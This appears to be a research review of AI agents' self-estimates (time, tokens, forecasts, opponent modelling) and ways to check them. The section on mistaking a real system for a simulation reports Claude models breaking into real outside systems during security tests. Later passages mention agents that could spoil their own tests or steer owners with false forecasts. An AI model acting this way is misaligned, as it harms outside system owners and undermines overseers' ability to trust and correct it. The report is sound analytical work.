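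GPT-5's estimates tended to be longer for longer tasks. Garikaparthi therefore tested whether models could pick the slower of two tasks, using 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task finished sooner. In one pair, a hard task about a medical report took 15 seconds and an easy one, writing a short story, took 22. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11 pairs, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. This evidence is weak, because if all four models had guessed at random, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one did this badly. In four of the pairs, the two times were also less than a second apart.

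### Tests on Claude Code and Codex

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, from August 2026, reports tests on longer tasks using Claude Code and Codex, the programs in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's models work as coding agents. When asked to rebuild an existing program, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, so its similar forecasts were about four times too high. Opus was no better at recognising short jobs, and on its runs of under 25 minutes it overestimated by as much as GPT-5.5 did.

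On a broader set of 235 tasks, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of 3 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 7. The errors were largest on short tasks. In October, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reported a later version with 222 tasks. Each agent made its forecast in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median running time | Average overestimate | Typical miss in either direction |
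|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 times | 3.8 times |

The same model, Sol, took part in both tests, so its improvement from 7 to 3 must come from the tasks, the procedure or the speed of OpenAI's servers. All three agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the true durations, so they could tell long tasks from short ones.

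Agents estimated how long finished work had taken much more accurately when they had timing information. With a tool that reported elapsed time, their answers were almost exact. Without the tool, Sol was still typically off by only 7%, because session records are full of timestamps. When the researchers removed these and other time cues, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable 5.1 and Astra by a factor of about 2.6.

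More information about the task did not help in the same way. In the earlier tests on rebuilding programs, giving agents the documentation and a chance to try out the program did not consistently improve their forecasts, and it made Sol's longer. Timestamps do not always lead to good decisions either. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) examined whether agents use their tools to refresh outdated information. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% on a measure of agreement with human judgement.

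### Estimates of token use

Agents make the opposite error about tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and companies charge for. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 programming tasks after inspecting the code. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never above 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. The shortfall was largest for the tokens an agent reads, which can run into millions because the agent rereads its whole history at every step. Some of the error is unavoidable, because the most expensive of four runs at the same task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.

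Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, replayed agents' work step by step and asked the same models to estimate a range for how much more of each resource they would use. The budget covered tokens in three settings, and money, time and storage space in a simulated warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated more often than they overestimated. After using 60% of the budget on runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time.

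An agent could therefore overestimate the time a job needs and underestimate the tokens it will use. Suppose a job needs 20 minutes and 3 million tokens, and the limits are 30 minutes and 2 million tokens. An agent that forecasts 60 minutes and 1 million tokens will turn the job down for lack of time. If its owner then extends the deadline, it will accept the job and run out of tokens.

### Do agents quote human schedules?

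A common explanation for the overlong time estimates is that models learned them from human schedules in their training text. This would explain why GPT-5 predicted minutes for work that took seconds, and why token estimates do not share the bias, since there is no human record of token use to copy. When Garikaparthi set GPT-5 to reason for longer, its typical overestimate fell from 7.8 times to 3.8 times, largely because the work took longer and so came closer to a human timescale.

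Newer agents, however, generally predict that they will finish faster than a human. The August tests included 4,100 sessions in which Fable 5 and Sol estimated how long a task would take them, another AI agent or a skilled professional. Fable 5 gave the professional about four times as long as itself, and Sol about three times. For one large program, Fable 5 predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a human. These agents may start from a human schedule and shorten it too little. On short tasks, where they overestimated most, they gave themselves no less time than a person.

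Another explanation is that a model cannot observe its own speed, which depends on hardware and settings that the prompt doesn't mention. This explains large errors but not their direction. It fits the small open models better, since their estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. With its optional reasoning mode on, Qwen3-8B wrote three to five times as much, but its estimates fell further below the true durations, as if they left out the reasoning. The small models may still have drawn on human schedules despite their low estimates, because they ran on slower local equipment, where a human-scale guess could be too short.

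Agents might also finish sooner than forecast because they give up early. Sol often stopped after about 30 minutes when rebuilding programs. But among runs that scored at least 95% in the August analysis, Fable 5 still overestimated the time by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by 9.9. If agents gave one typical figure for every task, that would explain the hour-and-a-half guesses, but not the October forecasts, which rose with the length of the task.

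Human schedules therefore probably contribute to the error, but none of these studies trained models with and without them to test this. Even a correctly converted human schedule would be a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use. Bai and colleagues found only a modest relationship between token use and experts' estimates of how long each task would take a professional. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

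### Patterns that no longer hold

An agent can also rely on a reference class that has recently stopped fitting. The forecasting company FutureSearch built a benchmark, BTF-2, from 1,417 questions about events in the last months of 2025. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues gave agents a fixed collection of web pages saved before the outcomes were known, so the agents could research each question without finding the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the four agents tested, with a Brier score of 0.131. A forecaster that gave every question the overall base rate would have scored about 0.20.

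Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus's worst forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in 24. One kind was extrapolating from a base rate after something had disrupted the process that produced it.

FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* gives the example of a forecast about the Council of the European Union, which had amended its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. In two runs, Opus put the chance of another amendment between 15 October and 31 December at 95%, but none was made. If amendments arrived at random at the earlier rate, the chance would have been about 68%, so a forecast of 95% also depends on the Council keeping to a regular schedule.

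The September package was comprehensive and timed to meet a mid-October deadline, and Opus noted that it might reduce the need for further action. This was a good reason to expect a pause, but Opus dismissed the possibility as contrary to "established patterns". This is the opposite of base rate neglect, because Opus relied on the record of similar cases despite evidence of a specific change.

Opus made a similar mistake about New York's 2025 mayoral election. It gave a 25% chance of at least 1.3 million ballots because no mayoral election there had reached that number since 2001. But the primary had already drawn as many voters as recent general elections, and turnout in the general election was 2.2 million. Opus also relied too heavily on a short trend. After Argentina's peso lost 6.5% in five days, Opus gave an 85% chance that the peso would be down at least 8% at the end of the year.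 The peso rallied after an election, and the fall by the end of the year was about 5%.

### What leaders say and what they want

The experts also found that Opus misjudged whether leaders would do what they said. A Nigerian lecturers' union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said of the next stage that there would be "no going back". Opus gave a 72% chance of a new national strike lasting at least a week. The president had also said the union would meet before deciding. Opus read this but left it out of its final reasoning. The union suspended the strike and later signed an agreement with the government. A more accurate forecasting system built by FutureSearch gave 30%, partly because talks were making progress and the union usually gave the government some time after a warning strike.

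In other cases Opus overlooked what leaders stood to gain. It gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste bill that had stalled for over a year, while the better system gave 70%. The house passed it two weeks later, shortly before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit. FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* reports that none of Opus's 17 searches mentioned the summit. A second run found out about the summit and still gave only 35%, so missing information was not the whole problem.

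In another example from FutureSearch, Opus gave a 25% chance that the US government would announce its road-safety grants by the end of the year, because officials were processing grants slowly. On 23 December the government announced $982 million in grants. FutureSearch says officials had saved them for one large announcement, which fits the timing but isn't the only possible explanation.

These cases show that the errors occur, but not how common they are. The experts looked only at Opus's worst forecasts, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong about 5% of the time when it states 95%. Those misses can easily look like too much faith in a pattern. FutureSearch's claim that agents expect repetition too often rests on one author's reading of cases, without a count that includes the patterns that held. Across all questions, the typical gap between Opus's stated probabilities and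 the observed frequencies was only about seven percentage points. The findings also come from one model and one period, and many of the questions were about politics and policy, where motives matter most.

The better system paid no less attention to past cases than Opus did. Another model ranked the considerations that each written forecast emphasised, and comparison with similar cases was in the top three for 39% of the better system's forecasts and 34% of Opus's. The systems differed much more in how often they emphasised how the forecast might turn out wrong, which was in the top three for 38% of the better system's forecasts and 10% of Opus's.

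### Mistaking a real system for a simulation

A wrong reference class can do more harm when an agent acts on it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reviewed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

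Most tests described as simulations probably are simulations, so that was a reasonable first assumption. Suppose one test in 1,000 is connected to real systems by mistake, and the agent then notices something 50 times as likely in a real setting as in a simulated one. The chance that the setting is real rises to about 5%. The test is still probably a simulation, but a 5% chance of breaking into someone else's computers is reason enough to stop and ask.

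## How well AI agents foresee opponents who adapt

An opponent in a contest may try to make an agent's forecasts fail, unlike the politicians whose motives Claude Opus 4.6 misread. The agent can misjudge such an opponent by ignoring how the opponent will respond, expecting a cleverer response than it gets, or failing to learn from what the opponent does. Most of the evidence on which of these mistakes language models make comes from simple games.

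### Hide-and-seek against programmed opponents

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had language models play repeated hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. In the main tests, each model played 20 matches of 50 rounds against each opponent. The model could see all earlier moves but was not told what kind of opponent it faced.

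The opponents were computer programs. Some followed simple habits, such as repeating a choice that won and changing one that lost. Others were designed to predict the model's choices. The simplest of these learned how often the model chose each place. The most advanced in the main tests allowed for the possibility that the model was trying to predict an opponent that learns.

Because the opponents were programmed, the researchers knew the exact probability of the opponent's next move and what the opponent expected the model to do, both of which stay hidden in a game against a person. They could therefore separately measure whether the model won, how well it predicted the next move, and how well it tracked the opponent's beliefs.

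A model can choose the best move without accurately estimating how likely its opponent is to make each move. If the hider is 55% likely to go left, the seeker should look left whether it estimates that probability at 51% or 99%. A model can also win by spotting a habit, without knowing what its opponent believes.

Larger models did not always play better. Against the most advanced program, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost an average of 4.9 points a match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. A player who tossed a coin every round would break even on average against any opponent, so both versions must have played in patterns that the program exploited.

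The same models can do very well against an opponent that does not try to predict them. In one role, the 72-billion-parameter version scored 48 out of 50 in every match against the program that repeats winning choices. Gemma 4, which reasoned before each move, gained 43.9 points a match as hider against that program but lost 1.8 against the most advanced program.

Agents sometimes played better without predicting their opponents better. Xie and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on recorded games labelled with the right strategy and move, and its scores against the most advanced program improved in both roles. But in a test on six recorded games, its forecasts of the opponent's next move were less accurate than always forecasting 50%.

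### When the model knows what its opponent believes

The researchers then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recorded ten-round games, so its answers could not affect play. Given only the moves so far, it estimated how likely the opponent thought it was to make a particular choice. Over 216 decisions, its estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points (mean squared error 0.027), compared with about 11 points (0.013) for always answering 50%.

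When GPT-5.4 had the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the next move to within a tenth of a percentage point in 52 of 54 decisions. The recorded moves also contained useful information. A predictor using the same history forecast the next move with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, though the predictor had the advantage of training on similar games.

In one test, GPT-5.4 faced the same 54 decisions with different information about its opponent's belief. It chose the best move 36 times (66.7%) when it used its own estimate of the belief, and 52 times (96.3%) when the researchers told it the true one. It did much worse with beliefs copied from other games, so the improvement depended on the information being correct.

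Xie and colleagues conclude that using information about an opponent's beliefs is easier than inferring those beliefs. The result supports this, but in a game with two choices, the opponent's belief nearly determines the answer. A hider who expects the seeker to look left will probably go right, so a seeker who knows what the hider expects needs only one more step of reasoning. The 54 decisions came from only six games, and GPT-5.4 is older than several models in the tests of self-estimates.

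Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, found a similar gap in games with more choices. In one, each player asks for between 50 and 70 points and receives that many, plus a bonus of 24 if the request is exactly two lower than the other player's. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on, so each request shows how many steps of reasoning the player took.

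The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two smaller open models. When the prompt stated how many steps of reasoning the opponent used, the models generally replied correctly, even when this required ten steps of their own. When they had to infer that number from 30 of the opponent's past moves, their accuracy fell sharply, though more in some games than in others. Their errors came mostly from reasoning the wrong number of steps, and they rarely miscalculated a reply.

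### Whether models expect opponents to be too clever

In the game Guess the Number, everyone picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. Suppose the fraction is one half. A player who expects the others to average 50 should guess about 25, and one who expects them to guess 25 should guess about 12. If everyone continues this reasoning, they all reach zero.

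Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models 16 versions of the game that other researchers had already run with people. Each prompt described the opponents, and each model answered 50 times per version without seeing any results. The models usually guessed lower than people had. HSE University, where some of the researchers work, announced that AI models overestimate people's rationality and often lose by playing "too smart".

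The data do not clearly support that claim. The study compares the models' guesses with the average human guess, but the winning number is only a fraction of that average, so a player who predicted people perfectly would also guess below the average. The table gives the average guesses in four versions of the game with 18 players, and the number that would have won against the original participants.

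| Opponents and fraction | People's average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Undergraduates, 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
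| Game theory conference audience, 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

Eleven of the 20 model averages are below the winning number and nine are above it. Only Llama's averages were all too low. GPT-4o classified 487 of Llama's 800 explanations across all versions as following the reasoning all the way to zero, compared with 16 of Claude's. Comparing averages with the winning number is a rough test, because an average doesn't show the spread of the guesses. Each model also read in its prompt that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, which may have led it to imitate them rather than try to beat them.

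All five models guessed lower against the conference audience than against the first-year students, but not by the right amount. The winning number fell by 7 points between those two groups, while GPT-4o mini's average fell by 2 and Gemini's by 16.

With two players and a fraction of two thirds, the lower number always wins, so a guess of zero can never lose. None of the models' 500 answers to the two-player versions included this reasoning, and the models unnecessarily tried to predict an opponent.

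People can also overrate AI. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants chose lower numbers against ChatGPT and Claude than against other people, although both models had picked 50. The mistake was harmless, since any number below 50 would have won. But an agent that competes with people cannot assume they will play against it the way they play against each other.

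Other games suggest that models' strategies can also be too simple. In Colonel Blotto, players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people beat language models in tournaments of this kind because the models' strategies were simpler and more stereotyped. Deeper reasoning helped only when it reached the level needed for the contest, and reasoning beyond that level gave no clear advantage.

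### Learning about an opponent during play

An agent that starts with the wrong idea of its opponent can correct it by watching. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4 play up to 100 hands of poker in each of 20 sessions. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. The agents also received advice on poker strategy in half of the sessions with notes and half of those without.

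The agents that kept notes described their opponents as aggressive or cautious, often within seven hands. Later they predicted what an opponent would do in a particular situation, and some considered what the opponent thought of them. Lin and Hou found no such opponent models in the sessions without notes, and concluded that agents need persistent memory to form them.

That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers looked for opponent models in the agents' notes and had forbidden the other agents to write notes. Those agents may have reasoned about their opponents without leaving a record. Among agents with strategy advice, those with notes followed a standard chart of opening moves 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without. The lower rate is some evidence that the agents with notes were trying to exploit particular opponents.

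However, the notes were not reliably accurate. Lin and Hou checked 56 descriptions against how the opponents had played, and 31 (55%) were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others. Guessing could easily have produced this result. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few lasting differences to find. A description based on seven hands also relies on a very small reference class.

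Other studies suggest that models are slow to adjust. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) found that models responded to changes more slowly than people did in rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen2.5 models in a ten-round game in which four players can pay into a shared fund. People usually pay in less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo takes this as evidence that the models do not revise their beliefs about others. But the other players were also models, and if they kept contributing, each model had little reason to revise its beliefs.

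### Errors in the measurements

Records of these games can misstate which moves a model chose. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined 1,855 games between seven models and retracted several findings from their own earlier paper. They had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. Some models used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no answer, so the software recorded a preset move as if the model had chosen it.

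When a model gave no answer, the software entered a preset move. This happened on 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns in a bluffing game and 78% of its turns in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The preset move in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to defect, and the earlier paper had credited the model with strategically timed defection. In an auction, the preset was the theoretically ideal bid, so a model that gave no answer appeared to bid perfectly.

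The wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model bluffs. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun rewrote the rules of the bluffing game in plainer terms, GPT-4o mini's bluffing rate with low numbers rose from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%. A rival that studied GPT-4o mini under one set of instructions could badly mispredict its play under another.

Competitions can have similar problems. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analysed 29,571 games from a contest with 944 submitted agents. In one of the contest's four types of game, the rankings partly rewarded agents for surviving while others made invalid moves.

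Pechon-Elkins and Chun argue that researchers need scripted opponents to show that a model is responding to the other player. The hide-and-seek study used them, so its results are more informative than most, despite the small samples.

### Which mistake agents make

The evidence is strongest that models fail to update on an opponent's moves. GPT-5.4 and the models in Zhang and Sarkar's study did well when they were told about the opponent, and much worse when they had to learn the same information from its moves. The poker notes are weaker evidence of the same problem.

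In the guessing games, only 23 of the 4,000 explanations contained no strategic reasoning, which is evidence against the idea that models simply ignore how others reason. But those prompts described the opponents and asked for a single guess. An agent in a long contest has to detect on its own that its opponent is learning, and the Qwen models that did worse than a coin toss may have failed to do so. Llama consistently expected too clever a response from opponents, while the other models erred in both directions.

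No agent in the hide-and-seek, guessing or poker experiments was asked to estimate the overall chance that its plan would succeed. The closest was a word game in the audit, in which players stated their confidence in a single guess. Good choices don't show that an agent can estimate this chance accurately. Suppose the purchasing agent's rival is equally likely to have prepared or not, so that bidding every day wins 44% of the time. An agent that overlooks the rival's response will expect to win 50% of the time. It will still be right to bid, because bidding is profitable whenever the chance of winning is above 40%, so no one could tell from its profits that it left the rival's response out of its forecast.

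## How an agent's estimates of its own plans can be checked

A log of the purchasing agent's forecasts and results could show that it had left its rival's response out of its forecast, but its profits could not. The gap between a 50% forecast and a 44% win rate is small, so detecting it reliably would take several hundred bids.

| Error | Check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates are too high or too low on average | Compare them with recorded outcomes | Needs comparable past plans |
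| Estimates only separate easy tasks from hard ones | Compare attempts at the same task | Needs tasks with both successes and failures |
| The record reflects the agent's reasons for acting | Act on randomly chosen occasions | Costs money, and some plans are too dangerous |
| An opponent will respond | Test against an opponent that is free to adapt | Covers only the responses that the test finds |
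| The agent missed a fault in its plan or its work | Ask a separate model to review it | Models tend to make the same mistakes |

### Recorded outcomes

The easiest check is to log each estimate before the result is known. Suppose an agent always puts its chance of success at 73% and succeeds 35% of the time, which were GPT-5.2-Codex's averages when it reviewed finished patches. Its Brier score is 0.35 × 0.27² + 0.65 × 0.73² = 0.372, compared with 0.228 if it always stated 35%.

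Twenty comparable outcomes are usually enough to expose a 38-point error. If the agent's true success rate were 73%, it would succeed on ten or fewer of 20 tasks only about 2% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time if the true rate were 35%. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 600 outcomes.

The developer can then recalibrate the agent by replacing every 73% with 35%. This corrects the level of the estimates but adds no discrimination. Even when estimates vary, a strictly increasing recalibration curve doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

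The correction also depends on the tasks that produced it, so the developer has to choose a reference class for it and can choose the wrong one. If the agent moves to easier work and succeeds 60% of the time, the corrected estimate of 35% is 25 points too low, while the original 73% would have been only 13 points too high.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

An agent's estimates can separate successes from failures well overall without showing how a particular attempt is going. Suppose an agent succeeds in nine of ten attempts at an easy task and one of ten attempts at a hard one, and always states 90% for the easy task and 10% for the hard one. Its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. But it gives the same estimate for every attempt at a given task, so an owner deciding whether to stop an attempt halfway can't use the estimate to tell whether that attempt is going better or worse than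 usual.

An agent's forecasts can also score well because of when in an attempt they are made. An agent with one simple step left can safely forecast success without judging its earlier work. If successful attempts finish early while failed ones run until they reach a limit, anyone can forecast failure late in an attempt by counting the steps.

Ashutosh Hathidara, of the software company SAP, separated these effects in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* In the main experiment, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a text-based household game called ALFWorld. With each action, it stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed.

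Hathidara trained the agent on its own attempts, six for each task. At every step, the reward for a stated confidence c was

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. A confidence of 60% earned 0.84 before a success and 0.64 before a failure. This is the Brier score turned upside down, so the agent earned most on average by stating the true chance. The training also rewarded success at the task. Hathidara tried four versions, each with a small extra term that affected how widely the estimates spread.

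Earlier methods mostly rewarded a model for accurately estimating whether its current answer or step was right. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which applies a similar outcome-based score to robots, gives an example of why this can fail. When a robot is holding nothing, its uncertainty about whether to open or close its gripper may be high, but the choice does not affect whether it completes the task.

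Training reduced the agent's average calibration gap from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Only about 5% of the agent's steps belonged to successful attempts (about 20% of attempts succeeded, but the failed ones lasted longer), and its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores over all steps were 0.044 to 0.054, about what they would have scored by giving the base rate at every step. As Hathidara notes, the calibration results therefore do not show that the agent had learned to tell successes from failures.

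The AUROC results are more informative. The pooled score compares every step of a successful attempt with every step of a failed one. The between-task score uses only the agent's average confidence on each task, and the within-task score compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. A depth-matched score also requires the two attempts to be at the same step.

| AUROC | Before training | After training, four versions |
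|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between-task, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Within-task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Depth-matched, all steps | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

The pooled score improved significantly in all four versions. The within-task and depth-matched scores did not improve significantly in any version. However, only 15 to 20 tasks had both successes and failures, so a modest gain could have gone undetected. Over whole attempts, counting steps still gave better pooled forecasts than the trained agent did.

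The agent had learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail, but it had not detectably learned to tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. Its pooled AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In one test before training, with the randomness in its answers turned off, it had stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks.

The earlier warning has some practical value. Among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate was 49% before training and between 56% and 66% after. But training would not have helped an owner who used the agent's average early confidence to pick the more promising half of the tasks, because the untrained agent already ranked whole tasks well once it had seen the results of its first actions.

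In a second game, TextWorld, within-task discrimination did improve during the first three steps. Hathidara compared the agent with one rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format, but the result was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether the confidence reward caused the improvement. In a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded less than 2% of the time, which left too few successes to study.

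### Acting at random

None of these comparisons can correct for the agent's reasons for acting. To learn how often it would win if it bid regardless of its reading, the purchasing agent can bid on 100 randomly chosen days. If the true win rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the test can easily distinguish it from 68%, which is 3.6 standard errors away. The agent must not choose the days itself, because that could bring back the confounding.

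On about 50 of those days the reading will be "weak", and the agent would have bid anyway. On the other 50 it makes a bid with an expected loss of £800, so the test costs about £40,000. If the agent logs its readings, it already knows its win rate on "weak" days and can save money by testing only on "strong" ones. Thirty bids on randomly chosen "strong" days would cost about £24,000 and measure the 32% win rate with a standard error of 8.5 percentage points. Averaging that rate with the 68% for "weak" days gives the 50% win rate across all days.

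Microsoft has used the same combination of logged and random data for adverts on Bing, its search engine. The system normally puts the most relevant adverts in the best positions, so its logs do not show how much position matters on its own. Placing adverts at random would show this but lose revenue. *Causal Transfer Random Forest* (Zeng, Bayir and colleagues, 2020) used a small random sample to learn which features affect clicks, then added the much larger logs to estimate click rates precisely.

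Small random changes to an agent's choices can be enough to check its estimates. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes an experiment that randomly varied the threshold for showing adverts in the main part of a results page. The researchers used the data to estimate what would happen at other thresholds, then lowered the threshold by about 18% for a separate group of searches. The results closely matched the estimates. The uncertainty grew sharply for thresholds outside the range they had tried, as it would for an agent that has never bid on a "strong" day.

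Choosing plans with some randomness also lets the owner score an agent's forecasts for plans the owner would normally reject, which makes it harder for the agent to steer the owner with false forecasts. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a market used to make decisions gives traders a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

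That chance can be small. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die before each decision. On 19 of the 20 numbers, the bets are cancelled and the decision-maker chooses freely. On the other, the bets count and a coin toss decides. But when a test is rare, the reward for a forecast must be correspondingly larger to keep its average value the same. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) point out that such rewards vary enormously and can expose the decision-maker to large losses.

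Wang and Pfeiffer propose scoring the forecasts against a separate signal, such as the decision-maker's impression of a plan, so that nobody has to carry out a bad plan to test a forecast. The signal must be related to the outcome, and the forecasters must not have seen it. For an AI agent, the signal could be another model's assessment, if the two models don't make the same mistakes.

Some plans are too dangerous to choose at random. Dynomight hopes NATO will not decide on a no-fly zone by tossing a coin, and an owner should not let an agent delete a customer database to find out whether the agent's warning was right.

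### When people choose what enters the test

A random draw gives the right answer only for the cases entered into it. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it measured how AI tools affect programmers' speed (METR, 2026). Its early 2025 study found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In August 2025 it began a second study with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each.

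By then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The study therefore missed many of the tasks and people that AI probably helped most. Some developers also didn't finish the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them.

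METR estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals ran from a large saving to a 9% slowdown. It concluded that the true saving was probably larger and that the study gave only very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to allow for the missing tasks and developers and estimated a speedup of about 20%. It deliberately used assumptions that favoured a high figure and did not present the result as a best guess.

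The purchasing agent could spoil its own test in the same way. Suppose it skips half of the randomly chosen days with a "strong" reading because those bids look hopeless. It then makes 50 bids on "weak" days and 25 on "strong" ones, and wins 56% of them instead of 50%. To prevent this, its owner should set the list of days in advance and make sure the agent bids on every one.

METR is considering a similar remedy, assigning the tasks instead of letting developers choose them. It is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments that more people would complete. Another option is to have each developer work either always or never with AI, but METR expects this would deter even more of the developers who rely on AI.

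### Opponents that are free to adapt

Random bids measure how the rival behaves now, and a short test may end before the rival notices. To learn how a plan fares once an opponent responds, the developer needs a test opponent that tries to defeat the plan.

Such a test can give a very different result from an agent's usual performance. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go far better than people do. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it did not play Go well. It won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, and human experts could learn to do the same.

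In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three kinds of defence for Go programs. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against the defended program. A developer who tests an agent only against known attacks could therefore greatly overestimate its chances against a new one.

*VGC-Bench* (2025) reports a similar result for competitive Pokémon battles. The best agent won all five games against an intermediate human player and two of five against an advanced one. It also beat a player who had qualified for the world championships. But an opponent trained against the agent for three million steps won almost every game, and strong human players also learned to beat the agent after enough games.

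A test like this shows that an agent can do at least this badly, but a better opponent might find more weaknesses. The test can also be too pessimistic as a forecast, because few real rivals can practise against an agent millions of times. A compromise is to strengthen the opponent in stages. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, warn that programs tested against a fixed opponent can learn to exploit its particular flaws. Whenever their programs stopped improving against the current opponent, they made the best program the new opponent.

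The agent should then report a range over the responses that seem plausible. For the purchasing agent's daily bids, the range is 38% to 50%, which includes the 40% needed to break even. For bids only on "weak" readings, it is 58% to 68%. That plan is profitable whether or not the rival prepares, so the agent can decide on it without knowing how likely the rival is to prepare.

The reported range is still only as reliable as the list of rival responses used to produce it. Suppose a test team playing the rival discovers that it can publish misleading prices that give the agent a "weak" reading every day. The agent would then bid every day, and its win rate against a prepared rival would fall to 38%, well below the range it had reported.

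### Review by another model

An agent usually checks its work before it finishes, for example by running tests. A pass may mean that the work is right or that the check missed a fault. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) points out that researchers need to record both the agent's verdict and the true result to tell which. Suppose an agent solves 35% of its tasks, and its check passes 95% of correct solutions and half of the wrong ones. A solution that passes has only a 51% chance of being correct.

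A separate model can do better if its developers train it for the job. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes Scout, a small model that learned from detailed records of where agents had gone wrong. Given several attempts at a task, it picks the one that looks best. This requires telling better attempts from worse ones at the same task, an ability that Hathidara's agent did not detectably gain.

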